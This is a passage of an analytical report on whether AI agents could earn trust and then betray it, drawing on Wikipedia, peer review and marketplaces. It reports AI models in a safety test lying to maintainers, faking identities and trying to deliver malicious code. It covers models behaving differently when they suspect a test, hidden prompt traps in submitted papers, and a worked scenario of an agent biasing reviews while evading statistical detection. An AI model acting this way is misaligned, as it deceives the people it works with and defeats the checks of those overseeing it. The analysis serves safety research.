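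Looking only at the last stage also misses some of the deception. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of its runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver malicious code. In 153 of its 200 runs, it reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test was due to end, so it might have gone further with a higher limit.

### Better training or awareness of being tested

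Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, and the company found a similar decline when it replayed the GitHub episode. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the episode, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model.

After Anthropic edited Mythos 5's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the model began the attack in only 13 per cent of replays. Once the attack was under way, it stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going. That may also explain why AISI's 16 edits made no difference, because they took effect when the agent was already about to submit its malicious change.

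XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend) may have contributed to the newer models' better behaviour. AISI can't rule out that they behaved better because they recognised a test. In the 100-scenario test, Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that its alignment might be being tested, but it identified that purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to raise the possibility unprompted.

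A model that believes the websites are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, since nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true, so its rate of 32 per cent may be too high as an estimate of how it would treat real people. Models may also behave better when they believe someone is checking their conduct, so the rates near zero for Anthropic's newer models may be too low.

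The stated reasons in the table do little to settle the dispute. A model that has learned to respect the limits of its task would write that an attack was out of bounds, but so would a model that suspected someone was reading its reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges a weakness in its replays. It tested the newer models on a transcript that Mythos 5 had produced, so they had to continue work that they might not have done the same way and might have found suspicious.

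Anthropic has since tried to measure awareness of testing directly, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the measure counts cases where a model internally treats a situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. It reports such cases in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. But cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would remain if the effect of awareness were removed.

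The size of the improvement also varies with the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The 30 per cent rate is still far higher than the single attempt in 300 runs that AISI recorded for Mythos 5.1 in its own scenarios.

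Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. As with a contributor's record, good results are hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can produce the same results as one that would behave well anyway. Another clean test does little to distinguish the two unless the model fails to recognise it as a test.

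AISI has been sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published one. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate incidents in the company's own cybersecurity tests.

### An attack without a reputation

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 lied to maintainers and kept lying after they objected. A patient attacker needs more than a willingness to lie. The agent's pull request was malicious from the start, and nobody had given the agent any authority to abuse, so the episode meets neither of the first two conditions for building trust in order to betray it.

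The incidents also took place over a much shorter period, from 25 to 28 July, whereas Jia Tan submitted sound work for more than two years. Mythos 5 turned to deception after other approaches had failed, and each lie served an immediate purpose. The "momentum" that Anthropic describes kept the agent for a few days on a course it had already chosen, but nothing in the episode indicates that it would have spent months fixing bugs for a chance to betray maintainers that it might never get.

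An agent with a longer plan would also have to remember it. If it worked from summaries, as Mythos 5 did, the plan would have to survive each one, or the agent would have to infer it again from its notes. An operator who read those notes might notice. This would be less of an obstacle if the operator wanted the betrayal, since the operator could simply supply the plan again at every stage. AISI's results bear more directly on that case, because they show what some models will do for an assigned goal when their safeguards are off. (How much easier this makes a patient attack is a separate argument about cost.)

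Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they studied only cybersecurity challenges and do not know how far the results extend to other situations. An agent that maintains a code library has an ordinary job and usually no reason to attack anyone. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested a situation closer to that one in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage its safety research. However, the models were older, and the company was already using them, so they did not first have to earn trust that they could then abuse.

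None of these studies let a model build a reputation over a long period before a tempting opportunity arose. An experiment on this would need to vary the opportunity, for example by letting some agents expect good work to earn them release rights while telling others doing the same work that they could not be promoted. If the first group did more honest work early on than the second and then betrayed the project once promoted, that would be much better evidence of patience than a single lie under pressure. The researchers would also have to control what the agents carried over between sessions, since an agent that never betrayed anyone might only have forgotten its plan.

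Such an experiment would be particularly vulnerable to the model realizing that it is being tested. A capable model might well suspect a test if it worked uneventfully on a simulated project for a long time and then suddenly had a chance to do great harm unobserved. If it was willing to wait for a better opportunity, it would then have a good reason to behave honestly in the experiment.

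## Wikipedia: from routine edits to administrator rights

An experiment on patience would need a setting like English Wikipedia, where months of good work lead to real power. Wikipedia publishes exactly what an account must do to get its first rights.

### Which rights depend on counting

The main levels, according to Wikipedia's user access levels page, are these:

| Level | How an editor gets it | What it adds |
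|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | automatically, after 4 days and 10 edits | creating articles, renaming pages, editing pages closed to the newest users |
| Extended confirmed | automatically, after 30 days and 500 edits | editing more heavily protected pages |
| Specialised rights, such as rollback and autopatrolled | by request to an administrator | undoing a run of edits at once; publishing new articles without the usual review |
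| Administrator | by community consensus after a discussion | deleting and protecting pages, blocking accounts, granting most lower rights |
| CheckUser and oversight | from the Arbitration Committee, after a process like the one for administrators | seeing the network addresses behind accounts; hiding material even from administrators |

The software awards the first two levels by counting edits and days, so nobody has to look at the edits. A person could make 500 edits in 30 days, about 17 a day, by fixing spelling mistakes each evening. An AI agent could make all 500 in a day, so the 30-day wait would delay it more than the work would. An administrator may revoke extended confirmed status from someone who reached it through many trivial edits, but has to notice those edits first.

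People decide who gets the remaining levels, sometimes with fairly little scrutiny. A single administrator can make an editor autopatrolled, which exempts the editor's new articles from the usual review by volunteer patrollers. In April 2024, 4,781 accounts had this right, while 861 accounts belonged to administrators. Even when the community discusses a candidate for administrator, participants often treat the number of edits as a proxy for experience.

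### Eostrix: a candidate for power

In October 2021 an editor called Eostrix stood for administrator. The nomination, in Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), praised a record of writing and behind-the-scenes work, with 22,000 edits in two years. By 20 October, 123 editors had supported Eostrix, one had opposed and two were neutral. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles Wikipedia's most serious disputes, then blocked the account as a sockpuppet of a banned editor named Icewhiz.

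The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that Icewhiz had been banned indefinitely on 1 October 2019 for harassment outside the site. The Eostrix account dates from about the same time. If the committee was right, Icewhiz was the kind of cheat that worried Friedman and Resnick, one who returns under a new name, and the 22,000 edits were a very large amount of work to earn trust again.

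*The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) quotes the editor Beeblebrox explaining the block. One committee member had pursued the suspicion for quite some time, and it became urgent when Eostrix stood for administrator. Beeblebrox thought the candidacy would probably have succeeded without that member's persistence.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion very well because the committee, which was not unanimous, published little or no evidence. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny the allegation, and someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it on another website. Members of that site said both accounts habitually wrote "all be it" for "albeit", a rare mistake that suggests a link between them but hardly proves it. Still, few Wikipedia editors questioned the block.

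Eostrix sought administrator rights but never got them, so the account meets at most the first two conditions for building trust in order to betray it. Nobody knows what its owner would have done as an administrator. One commenter on the Signpost article doubted that this was an attack on Wikipedia.

Other commenters tried to work out who had gained from the two years. One estimated that 22,000 edits, at two minutes each, would have taken more than 700 hours, and thought that was a lot of free work for a project Icewhiz didn't seem to believe in. Another replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that 84 per cent of those were automated. On that count, the ordinary article edits had taken about 48 hours, far less than the community spent on the investigation. The 48-hour figure leaves out everything Eostrix did outside articles, so it probably understates the effort,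 but it does show that the total number of edits is a poor measure of the work involved.

### Zhemao and Essjay: belief and deference

Zhemao, an editor of Chinese Wikipedia, began embellishing Chinese history in 2010. Between 2012 and 2022 she wrote more than 200 connected articles about medieval Russia that were largely invented. They described wars, princes and a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that had no such mine.

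Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four sockpuppets, one of which posed as a doctoral student in Russian history. Another had a history going back to 2010 but came under her control only in 2019, so she had not earned all of its reputation herself. Her articles were long and full of references, and Chinese editors usually checked that sources were present but not that obscure ones supported the text. One of her articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, became a "featured article", a mark of the highest quality, and editors translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. Early in 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award for her work.

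The novelist Yifan exposed her that June. He was researching a book and liked the story of the silver mine, but noticed that the Russian Wikipedia had much shorter articles on these subjects or none. He asked Russian speakers to check the references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. Zhemao apologised the same month. She had no advanced degree, could not read Russian fluently, and had filled the gaps in machine translations with her own inventions.

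Zhemao's case is an imperfect example of building trust in order to betray it, because her reputation came largely from the false articles themselves. It is closer to a long fraud in which each success made the next easier.

The editor known as Essjay won deference by claiming false credentials. From 2005 he presented himself as a tenured professor of religion with doctorates in theology and canon law. In a dispute over whether *Catholicism for Dummies* was a good enough source, he told other editors, "This is a text I often require for my students". He became an administrator and later joined the Arbitration Committee, and The New Yorker interviewed him in 2006. He was really Ryan Jordan, aged 24, who had no advanced degree and had never taught.

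Jordan more or less exposed himself when the company Wikia hired him in January 2007 and he put his real name on his profile there. Other editors asked why it didn't match his earlier claims. A critic of Wikipedia wrote to The New Yorker, which published a correction in late February. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, at first defended Jordan's use of a pseudonym, but changed his mind when he learned that Jordan had used the false credentials in arguments over articles. In early March, Wales asked him to resign.

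Jordan seems to have done a great deal of real work. The scandal was about his misuse of other editors' respect for professors, not of his administrator's tools. He gained that respect by falsely claiming to be a professor rather than through his work on Wikipedia. Wales suggested verifying credentials, but the community rejected a proposal to require evidence from anyone who cited their credentials in a dispute.

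Administrator tools would not have helped Zhemao invent history, and Jordan did not need them to win an argument. Vetting candidates for administrator therefore does little to prevent two of these three kinds of misuse.

### Defences that depend on who is editing

Wikipedia keeps every version of a page, so anyone can see who changed a sentence and restore the earlier text. This works the same way whether the editor was a professor, a sockpuppet or an AI agent. Other defences depend on identifying who is behind an account.

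The main one is CheckUser, which shows the network addresses an account has used and the accounts that have used a given address. Only 54 people had access in April 2024, and a log records each search they make. People who edit without registering now get temporary accounts. Authorised users may look up the addresses behind these accounts only to deal with abuse, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*.

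After the Eostrix affair, several editors suggested running this check on every candidate for administrator. Some objected on privacy grounds. Others argued that it would not have exposed Eostrix, and that such checks don't help without a prior reason for suspicion. One commenter considered the tool almost useless against a determined sockpuppeteer and preferred to judge by behaviour. Editors call this the duck test: an account that writes and argues like a banned editor probably belongs to that editor.

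The duck test requires a known user to compare the account with. Icewhiz had left years of edits and arguments, but an AI agent or a person with no previous account leaves investigators nothing to match. If an agent replaces a blocked account, its writing may be poor evidence of who controls it. It wouldn't necessarily share its operator's writing habits, such as misspelling "albeit". Two agents run by different people could sound alike if they used the same model, and one person's agents could sound different if they used different models.

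Limits on administrators don't require anyone to guess who is behind an account. Administrators get no extra say over what an article contains. If one administrator deletes a page, the others can still read it and restore it. Administrators can't promote anyone to administrator. A separate group, the bureaucrats, does that after the community has decided. The oversight right lets its holders hide material from administrators, but each of the about 44 people who had it in April 2024 could see what the others had hidden. The community also removes people who misuse their position or lose its confidence. Three administrators lost their rights in the year covered by The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2021).

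One administrator can still do considerable harm before colleagues react, and can grant lower rights, including autopatrolled status, to other accounts. But an administrator would struggle to do much of this unseen, whereas Jia Tan could build and sign a release of XZ Utils alone.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of them as a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. Patrollers recognised the style of a language model and flagged the account on 6 March. It soon replied that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, and it added a notice to its user page.

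One editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account. Several days later the blocking editor asked what the agent's purpose had been, and it answered at length, naming its alleged operator. When an editor tried the string again, it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent responded by complaining about that editor's conduct, and lost the right to edit even its own discussion page.

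The agent complained on a blog, where it insisted that it had chosen its own subjects and cited verifiable sources, as 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports. According to Gizmodo, the operator later conceded that the blog posts may have been the operator's suggestion. The posts are therefore weak evidence of what an agent does on its own initiative, as is MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh.

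On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was adding machine-written text to various articles and ignoring warnings. They blocked it too.

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced that agents had edited its wikis without approval and that it believed OpenAI had operated them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's finding that almost all the edits were tests and none were on pages general readers would see. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) adds that some were potentially malicious attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation found no sign that the agents had stolen information from it.

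A search by the Foundation, rather than ordinary patrolling, brought these edits to public attention. The Foundation began looking after other organisations reported agents misbehaving on their sites, and it was concerned about how much effort the search took.

None of these agents is known to have spent months earning trust. TomWikiAssist was caught within about a week while writing whole articles, the activity most likely to give an agent away. Much of the routine work that builds an editor's record involves hardly any prose, so an agent that reversed vandalism or corrected dates would leave patrollers little style to recognise. In a discussion among editors that began in February, one participant bet that anyone taking part could run an agent on Wikipedia undetected. The known cases don't show whether someone already has.

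### What the rules now allow

Wikipedia has long allowed bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves their tasks in advance. An approved bot has a narrow job and gets less scrutiny than a human editor, but administrators quickly block it if it does anything else. These rules work for a program that fixes one kind of broken link, but they suit an autonomous agent badly because it decides for itself what to do, which leaves the community no fixed task to approve.

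Editors also disagreed about whether an existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Some thought it covered agents regardless of the technology they used. Others replied that people usually worry about bots because of their speed and volume, but an agent can work at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors adopted a stricter rule on AI-generated text. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support for it in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The old guideline only forbade using language models to write new articles from scratch. The new one also forbids using them to generate or rewrite text in existing articles, except to suggest small improvements to an editor's own writing or help with translation. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) quotes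 an editor who saw the mood shifting from cautious optimism to "genuine worry".

The ban was still in force in late October, when the volunteer Ellia Lebleu spoke to IBTimes UK about changing detection methods and the unreliable citations in AI-written text (*English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026). The rule is a modest obstacle to a patient deceiver. It lets editors remove machine-written text without first debating its quality, but they still have to recognise it. A rule against undisclosed bots is also unlikely to deter someone who plans to betray the community's trust.

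### Whether betrayal is cheap to repair

People often respond to such worries by pointing out that almost everything on Wikipedia can be undone. If a rogue administrator deleted a popular article or blocked a hundred editors, other administrators could restore the article and lift the blocks, perhaps within minutes. A software backdoor, by contrast, may already have let an intruder into other people's computers by the time anyone removes it. An agent that took two years to earn its reputation on Wikipedia would therefore gain little by using it for acts that everyone notices.

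The reply is much weaker for false text, because editors can't repair the damage until someone notices it. In May 2005 an unregistered editor who was active for eleven minutes created an article on Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Australian Aboriginal god. The article was two sentences long, cited nothing and was easy to delete once someone recognised the hoax, but it survived for almost ten years.

How many people a falsehood misleads depends on how long it stands as well as how prominent it is. If vandals deface an article that 100,000 people read each day and an editor restores it in five minutes, about 350 people will have seen the damage. A false claim in an article with only 50 readers a day would be read more than 180,000 times in ten years, although reversing it takes no longer.

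The Jar'Edo Wens hoax also shows that a falsehood can last without any reputation behind it because few people look at it. Trust matters more when the text attracts attention. A newcomer who added 200 detailed articles on Russian history would probably have faced questions that Zhemao's supposed doctorate and standing helped her avoid. On English Wikipedia, an autopatrolled editor's new articles would skip the review that caught TomWikiAssist.

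A long deception is also harder to repair. Volunteers had to go through Zhemao's edits to more than 300 articles, sometimes with help from specialists, because she had mixed real people and places with invented ones. They deleted most of the articles she had created within the month but were still checking her other edits a month later. Deleting an article from Chinese Wikipedia doesn't remove its translations or correct what readers have already repeated elsewhere.

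A few roles let people do harm that no edit can reverse. A CheckUser who copied the network addresses behind an editor's account could help someone find that person. Interface administrators, of whom there were nine in April 2024, can change code that runs in readers' browsers. CheckUsers must sign a confidentiality agreement, and only an existing administrator who uses two-factor authentication can become an interface administrator. Two-factor authentication helps keep thieves out of an account, but it doesn't stop an owner who earned the role in order to misuse it.

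## Peer review: false reviewers, collusion and AI-written reports

A peer reviewer's record is mostly hidden from outsiders, whereas anyone can look up the actions taken from a Wikipedia administrator's account. Even authors, who see the reports on their own papers, seldom learn who wrote them.

### How researchers gain authority

Journal editors pick reviewers largely by their published papers. Large computer science conferences, which often matter as much as journals in that field, need too many reviewers to choose them so carefully. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. The conference required some of them to review because they had submitted papers.

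Other conferences recruit volunteers through online forms. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisers check whether an applicant's stated position and publications show enough expertise. Many conferences also automatically import the previous year's reviewer list, so one successful application can lead to years of invitations.

Editors can overrule reviewers, so they have more power. At ICML, 1,728 area chairs did a similar job, each recommending decisions on about 14 papers.

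Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, require less of newcomers than journals do. In August 2025, according to Shah and colleagues, arXiv required new authors from institutions it had not verified to get an endorsement from someone who had already published there. The endorsement allows a newcomer to post a paper but does not certify that the paper is correct.

### Reviews under false names

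Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean researcher who studied plant compounds, reviewed his own papers by giving journals false contact details for the reviewers he suggested. One editor, Claudiu Supuran, became suspicious when reviews came back within a day or two, according to The Scientist's *Scientists review own papers*. Supuran sent the paper to two more reviewers he chose himself, who liked it, and the journal published it. When Moon submitted more papers, Supuran noticed that many of the suggested reviewers had Gmail or Yahoo addresses instead of university ones. The scheme became public in 2012, and Moon's retraction count grew to 35, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction count grows to 35 for scientist who faked emails*.

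A larger case followed at the *Journal of Vibration and Control*. In July 2014 its publisher, SAGE, retracted 60 articles after a 14-month investigation into a ring that used assumed and invented identities. SAGE's announcement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014), says it strongly suspected Peter Chen, a researcher in Taiwan. Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014) reports that the ring may have used as many as 130 email accounts and that Chen reviewed his own work at least once. Scientific American reports that a couple of authors asked SAGE to reinstate their papers, but SAGE refused to make exceptions, even for authors who had known nothing of the ring. By August 2015, publishers had retracted about 250 papers for fake reviews in three years, according to Retraction Watch's *17 retractions from SAGE journals* (2015).

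The same kind of fraud later appeared in AI research. Staff at OpenReview, a platform that manages reviewing for most leading AI conferences, found 94 false reviewer profiles in investigations in 2024 and 2025. Shah and colleagues report that dishonest researchers had signed up with other people's names and publication lists, then tried to get assigned their own papers to review.

None of these people needed to build trust first. Moon and the SAGE ring exploited journals that accepted the reviewers authors suggested, and the people behind the false profiles at AI conferences used other people's reputations.

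### Real reviewers who trade favours

In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described another kind of fraud in Communications of the ACM, committed by real researchers who had been invited to review. Conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers and let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Members of a collusion ring told one another the titles of their papers, hid their connections, bid for each other's work and praised the papers they were assigned. Some privately lobbied area chairs or threatened honest reviewers. Three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*.

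These reviewers did rely on real standing for their favours, since their earlier work had earned them a say over other people's papers. They don't fit the three conditions perfectly, because some members used duplicate accounts and some may have owed part of their record to the ring. There is also little sign that anyone became a reviewer for this purpose, so they look more like the honest maintainer who later takes a bribe than like Jia Tan.

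Members of a collusion ring no longer need to know each other. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found researchers openly advertising on social media for strangers who would trade bids and high scores with them. It is puzzling that such deals hold, because in a single round each partner would do better to take the favour and not return it. Praising a partner's paper takes effort and risks punishment, while the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner separately decides to write.

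Xing and Brian argue that colluding reviewers keep their bargains because the rounds repeat. Authors see their own reviews, another deadline arrives within months, and members of the recruitment group remember who kept the bargain, so the cheats have their own reputation system. In a simplified version, suppose two partners are always assigned each other's papers, and a dishonest review takes effort and risk *c* from its writer and gives the partner a benefit *b*. Each is then better off keeping the bargain if their discount factor is at least *c* ÷ *b*. If AI reduced the effort and risk of writing a convincing review from half of *b* to a tenth, the required discount factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so even quite impatient partners could rely on each other.

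In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a deal between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by only 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so the organisers would not have noticed it from their usual statistics.

### How many reviews AI writes

AI now writes many peer reviews, although estimates of how many vary widely. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Pangram's detector classified 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, but when the company tested it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none as fully AI-generated.

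In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on reviews from several conferences, setting each detector's threshold to flag only one in 1,000 reviews written before 2023.

| Conference | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
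| NeurIPS 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| ICML 2025 | 35.5% | 16.6% |
| ICML 2026 | 51.5% | 30.2% |

(The ICLR 2027 reviews became public in November 2026.) Much of the disagreement probably arises because the detectors count different things. When Gusev had an AI model polish reviews that people had written, MELD flagged 39.5 per cent of them and GigaCheck 7.7 per cent. When five models wrote reviews from the paper alone, MELD flagged all of them and GigaCheck 65.6 per cent. MELD's figures therefore include many human-written reviews that AI edited, while GigaCheck's miss some reviews that AI wrote outright. The share written entirely by AI is probably between the two detectors' figures, as is Pangram's figure of 21 per cent for ICLR 2026.

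Journals have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 12 per cent for Nature Communications in 2025.

### What the organisers did

ICML 2026 assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI and others to one that let them use it to understand papers and polish their writing. It hid instructions in the submitted PDFs telling any AI model to include two specific phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer writing without AI was very unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

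The trap mostly caught people who pasted an AI model's answer straight into the form, and it probably missed many others. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban told Kim and colleagues that they had used AI. Under the other policy, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one forbidden use.

Kim and colleagues also compared the two policies by assigning some papers and reviewers at random. Acceptance rates were similar, at 26.5 and 27.0 per cent. This is weak evidence that AI reviews are harmless, because so many people ignored the rules that the experiment was more a test of the policies than of reviews with and without AI.

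ICLR was more cautious about punishing anyone based on a detector's result alone. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* explains that the organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classified one as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the review's quality, and reviewers they repeatedly flagged for poor work will lose their place in the reviewer pool. The organisers also rejected papers that cited nonexistent works, after at least three people had checked each case.

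### AI authors and an invitation to review

An AI-written paper can pass review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI, with the organisers' agreement, submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference. Later that year, Emi found several hundred fully AI-generated submissions to the main conference, and found that papers with more AI text received lower scores. Models have improved considerably since, and Gusev discloses that two of them wrote all the code and text of *Twice-Told Critiques* from the author's idea and outlines.

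*Project Rachel* (Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal, 2025) tested more directly whether an AI can gain academic standing. The researchers created an academic identity called Rachel So and published more than ten AI-generated papers under that name from March 2025. They described Rachel So as an "AI scientist" in the papers, but this wasn't obvious from the Google Scholar profile. On 16 August, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a paper, apparently unaware that no such person existed. The researchers declined the invitation.

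The invitation to review had come after five months, and none of the papers had been peer reviewed, because Monperrus and colleagues had put them on a website themselves. One invitation can't show how often this would work, and the journal might have noticed something later. Still, it gave an AI persona a chance at the first real authority that academic publishing offers, based on a publication list no editor had examined.

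Undisclosed use of AI in ordinary reviews is a different problem. A researcher who has a model write a review may break a promise and mislead the authors, but the researcher had already been invited to review. The model gains no standing of its own and has no plan to use the researcher's. Still, the practice makes a reviewer's record harder to interpret, as with any account whose owner can switch models.

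### An agent that reviews honestly for two years

Suppose an agent reviews for three large conferences a year under an identity that the organisers accept. ICLR 2026 reviewers wrote about four reviews each, so at that rate the agent writes about 24 careful, fair reviews in its first two years. From then on, at each conference, it inflates the score of one paper from a particular research group and still judges the rest honestly.

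An area chair would see a well-argued review that was somewhat kinder than the others, which happens all the time. Littman recalls that in 2014 a leading AI conference had two separate committees judge the same tenth of its submissions, and one committee rejected almost 60 per cent of the papers the other accepted. A detector wouldn't help much either. If it flagged the review as AI-written, it would also flag many that AI had written for honest but overworked people, and Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores anyway.

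The organisers could look for a pattern over time, but it would emerge slowly. Suppose an honest reviewer's scores typically differ from the other reviewers' average by 1.5 points (one standard deviation), and the agent adds 1.5 points to the score of each favoured paper. Among 18,000 reviewers, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 24 honest people by chance. Raising the threshold to four would reduce that to fewer than one, but the agent's bias would reach it, on average, only after 16 favoured papers. If the agent reviewed one such paper a year, that would take 16 years, even if the organisers already knew which research group to check. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, similarly warn that there is too little data on each reviewer to use the statistical methods that catch fake product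 reviews.

The agent's gain is also modest, because it is only one of three or four reviewers. The honest reviewers can usually outvote it, though this protection depends on their reading the paper independently. Gusev measured the share of problems in the shorter of two reviews that also appeared in the other. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in 2026 to 21.3 per cent in 2027. Pairs of reviews that MELD flagged overlapped more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. If the other reviewers rely on similar models, they may miss the same flaws, and the agent would face less opposition when it deliberately left one out of its review.

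The agent may not have needed the two years of honest reviewing. If it could have got the same invitation through a sign-up form, it exploited hardly any trust that it had earned by reviewing. Its diligence would matter much more if it led to a position as an area chair, making recommendations on 14 papers, or as a journal editor who chooses the reviewers.

### What the defences would change

Random assignment limits what the agent can do, however good its record. Organisers normally match papers to the most suitable reviewers, taking bids into account, so a reviewer who knows the system may be able to get a chosen paper. Jecmen and colleagues instead set a maximum probability for every match. With a limit of 50 per cent, their method kept 90.8 per cent of the best possible match quality on data from ICLR 2018. An agent that could previously count on getting its chosen paper would now get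 it at most half the time, but it would also leave evidence half as fast. A journal editor with only a few qualified experts to choose from has less scope to randomise.

Xing and Brian point out that randomness also keeps members of a human ring from knowing who has cheated them, because a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and lost. That benefit would disappear if one person controlled all the reviewing agents, since the agents would have no need to police each other.

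Conflict checks, which keep reviewers away from co-authors and colleagues, would find little. The strangers in Xing and Brian's study had no such ties, and an agent's link to the group it favours could be just as invisible. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign reviewers so that authors don't review each other's papers in a circle, but an agent that wants nothing in return creates no circle. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusive bidding, found that suspicious bids are also poor proof of collusion, because honest experts in the same field bid for each other's papers too.

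An agent without papers of its own would also escape ICML's main penalty for reviewers who fail in their duties. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that such reviewers may have all their own submissions rejected, which would be a substantial loss for most researchers.

Verifying reviewers' identities would have stopped Moon, the SAGE ring and the 94 false profiles. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that anyone who signs up to review controls the account or email address used to submit the publications they list. This would make it harder to invent or impersonate a reviewer, but it would do nothing about the rings Littman described, whose members mostly used their own names, or about a real researcher who lets an agent do the reviewing.

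Open reports help outsiders find problems that are spread across a whole conference. Emi and Gusev could measure AI use at ICLR because it publishes its reviews. But the reviews are anonymous, so readers can't tell which ones came from the same person, and the agent's pattern would stay hidden. Signed reviews would reveal it, but they would also make reviewers easier to pressure. ICLR saw this risk in November 2025, when a software fault exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* describes attempts at collusion and outsiders who harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. The organisers restored the reviews to their state before the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair.

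Conferences could combine their records while keeping names private. According to *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), this should make rings much easier to detect. In the example above, pooling records from three conferences would cut the wait from 16 years to a little over five. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* already provides for a list of people who have broken its rules, which ICML may share with other venues on request, but reviewers are added only after they are caught.

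## Marketplaces, freelance platforms and bug bounties

A busy online seller can collect hundreds of ratings in a month, while a conference reviewer may write a dozen reports a year. Good ratings bring a seller better placement and more buyers, and make people more willing to place large orders. Many marketplaces also limit how much new sellers can sell and hold their money until the goods arrive, then raise the limit and pay sooner as good ratings accumulate.

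### What happened to eBay sellers after a bad rating

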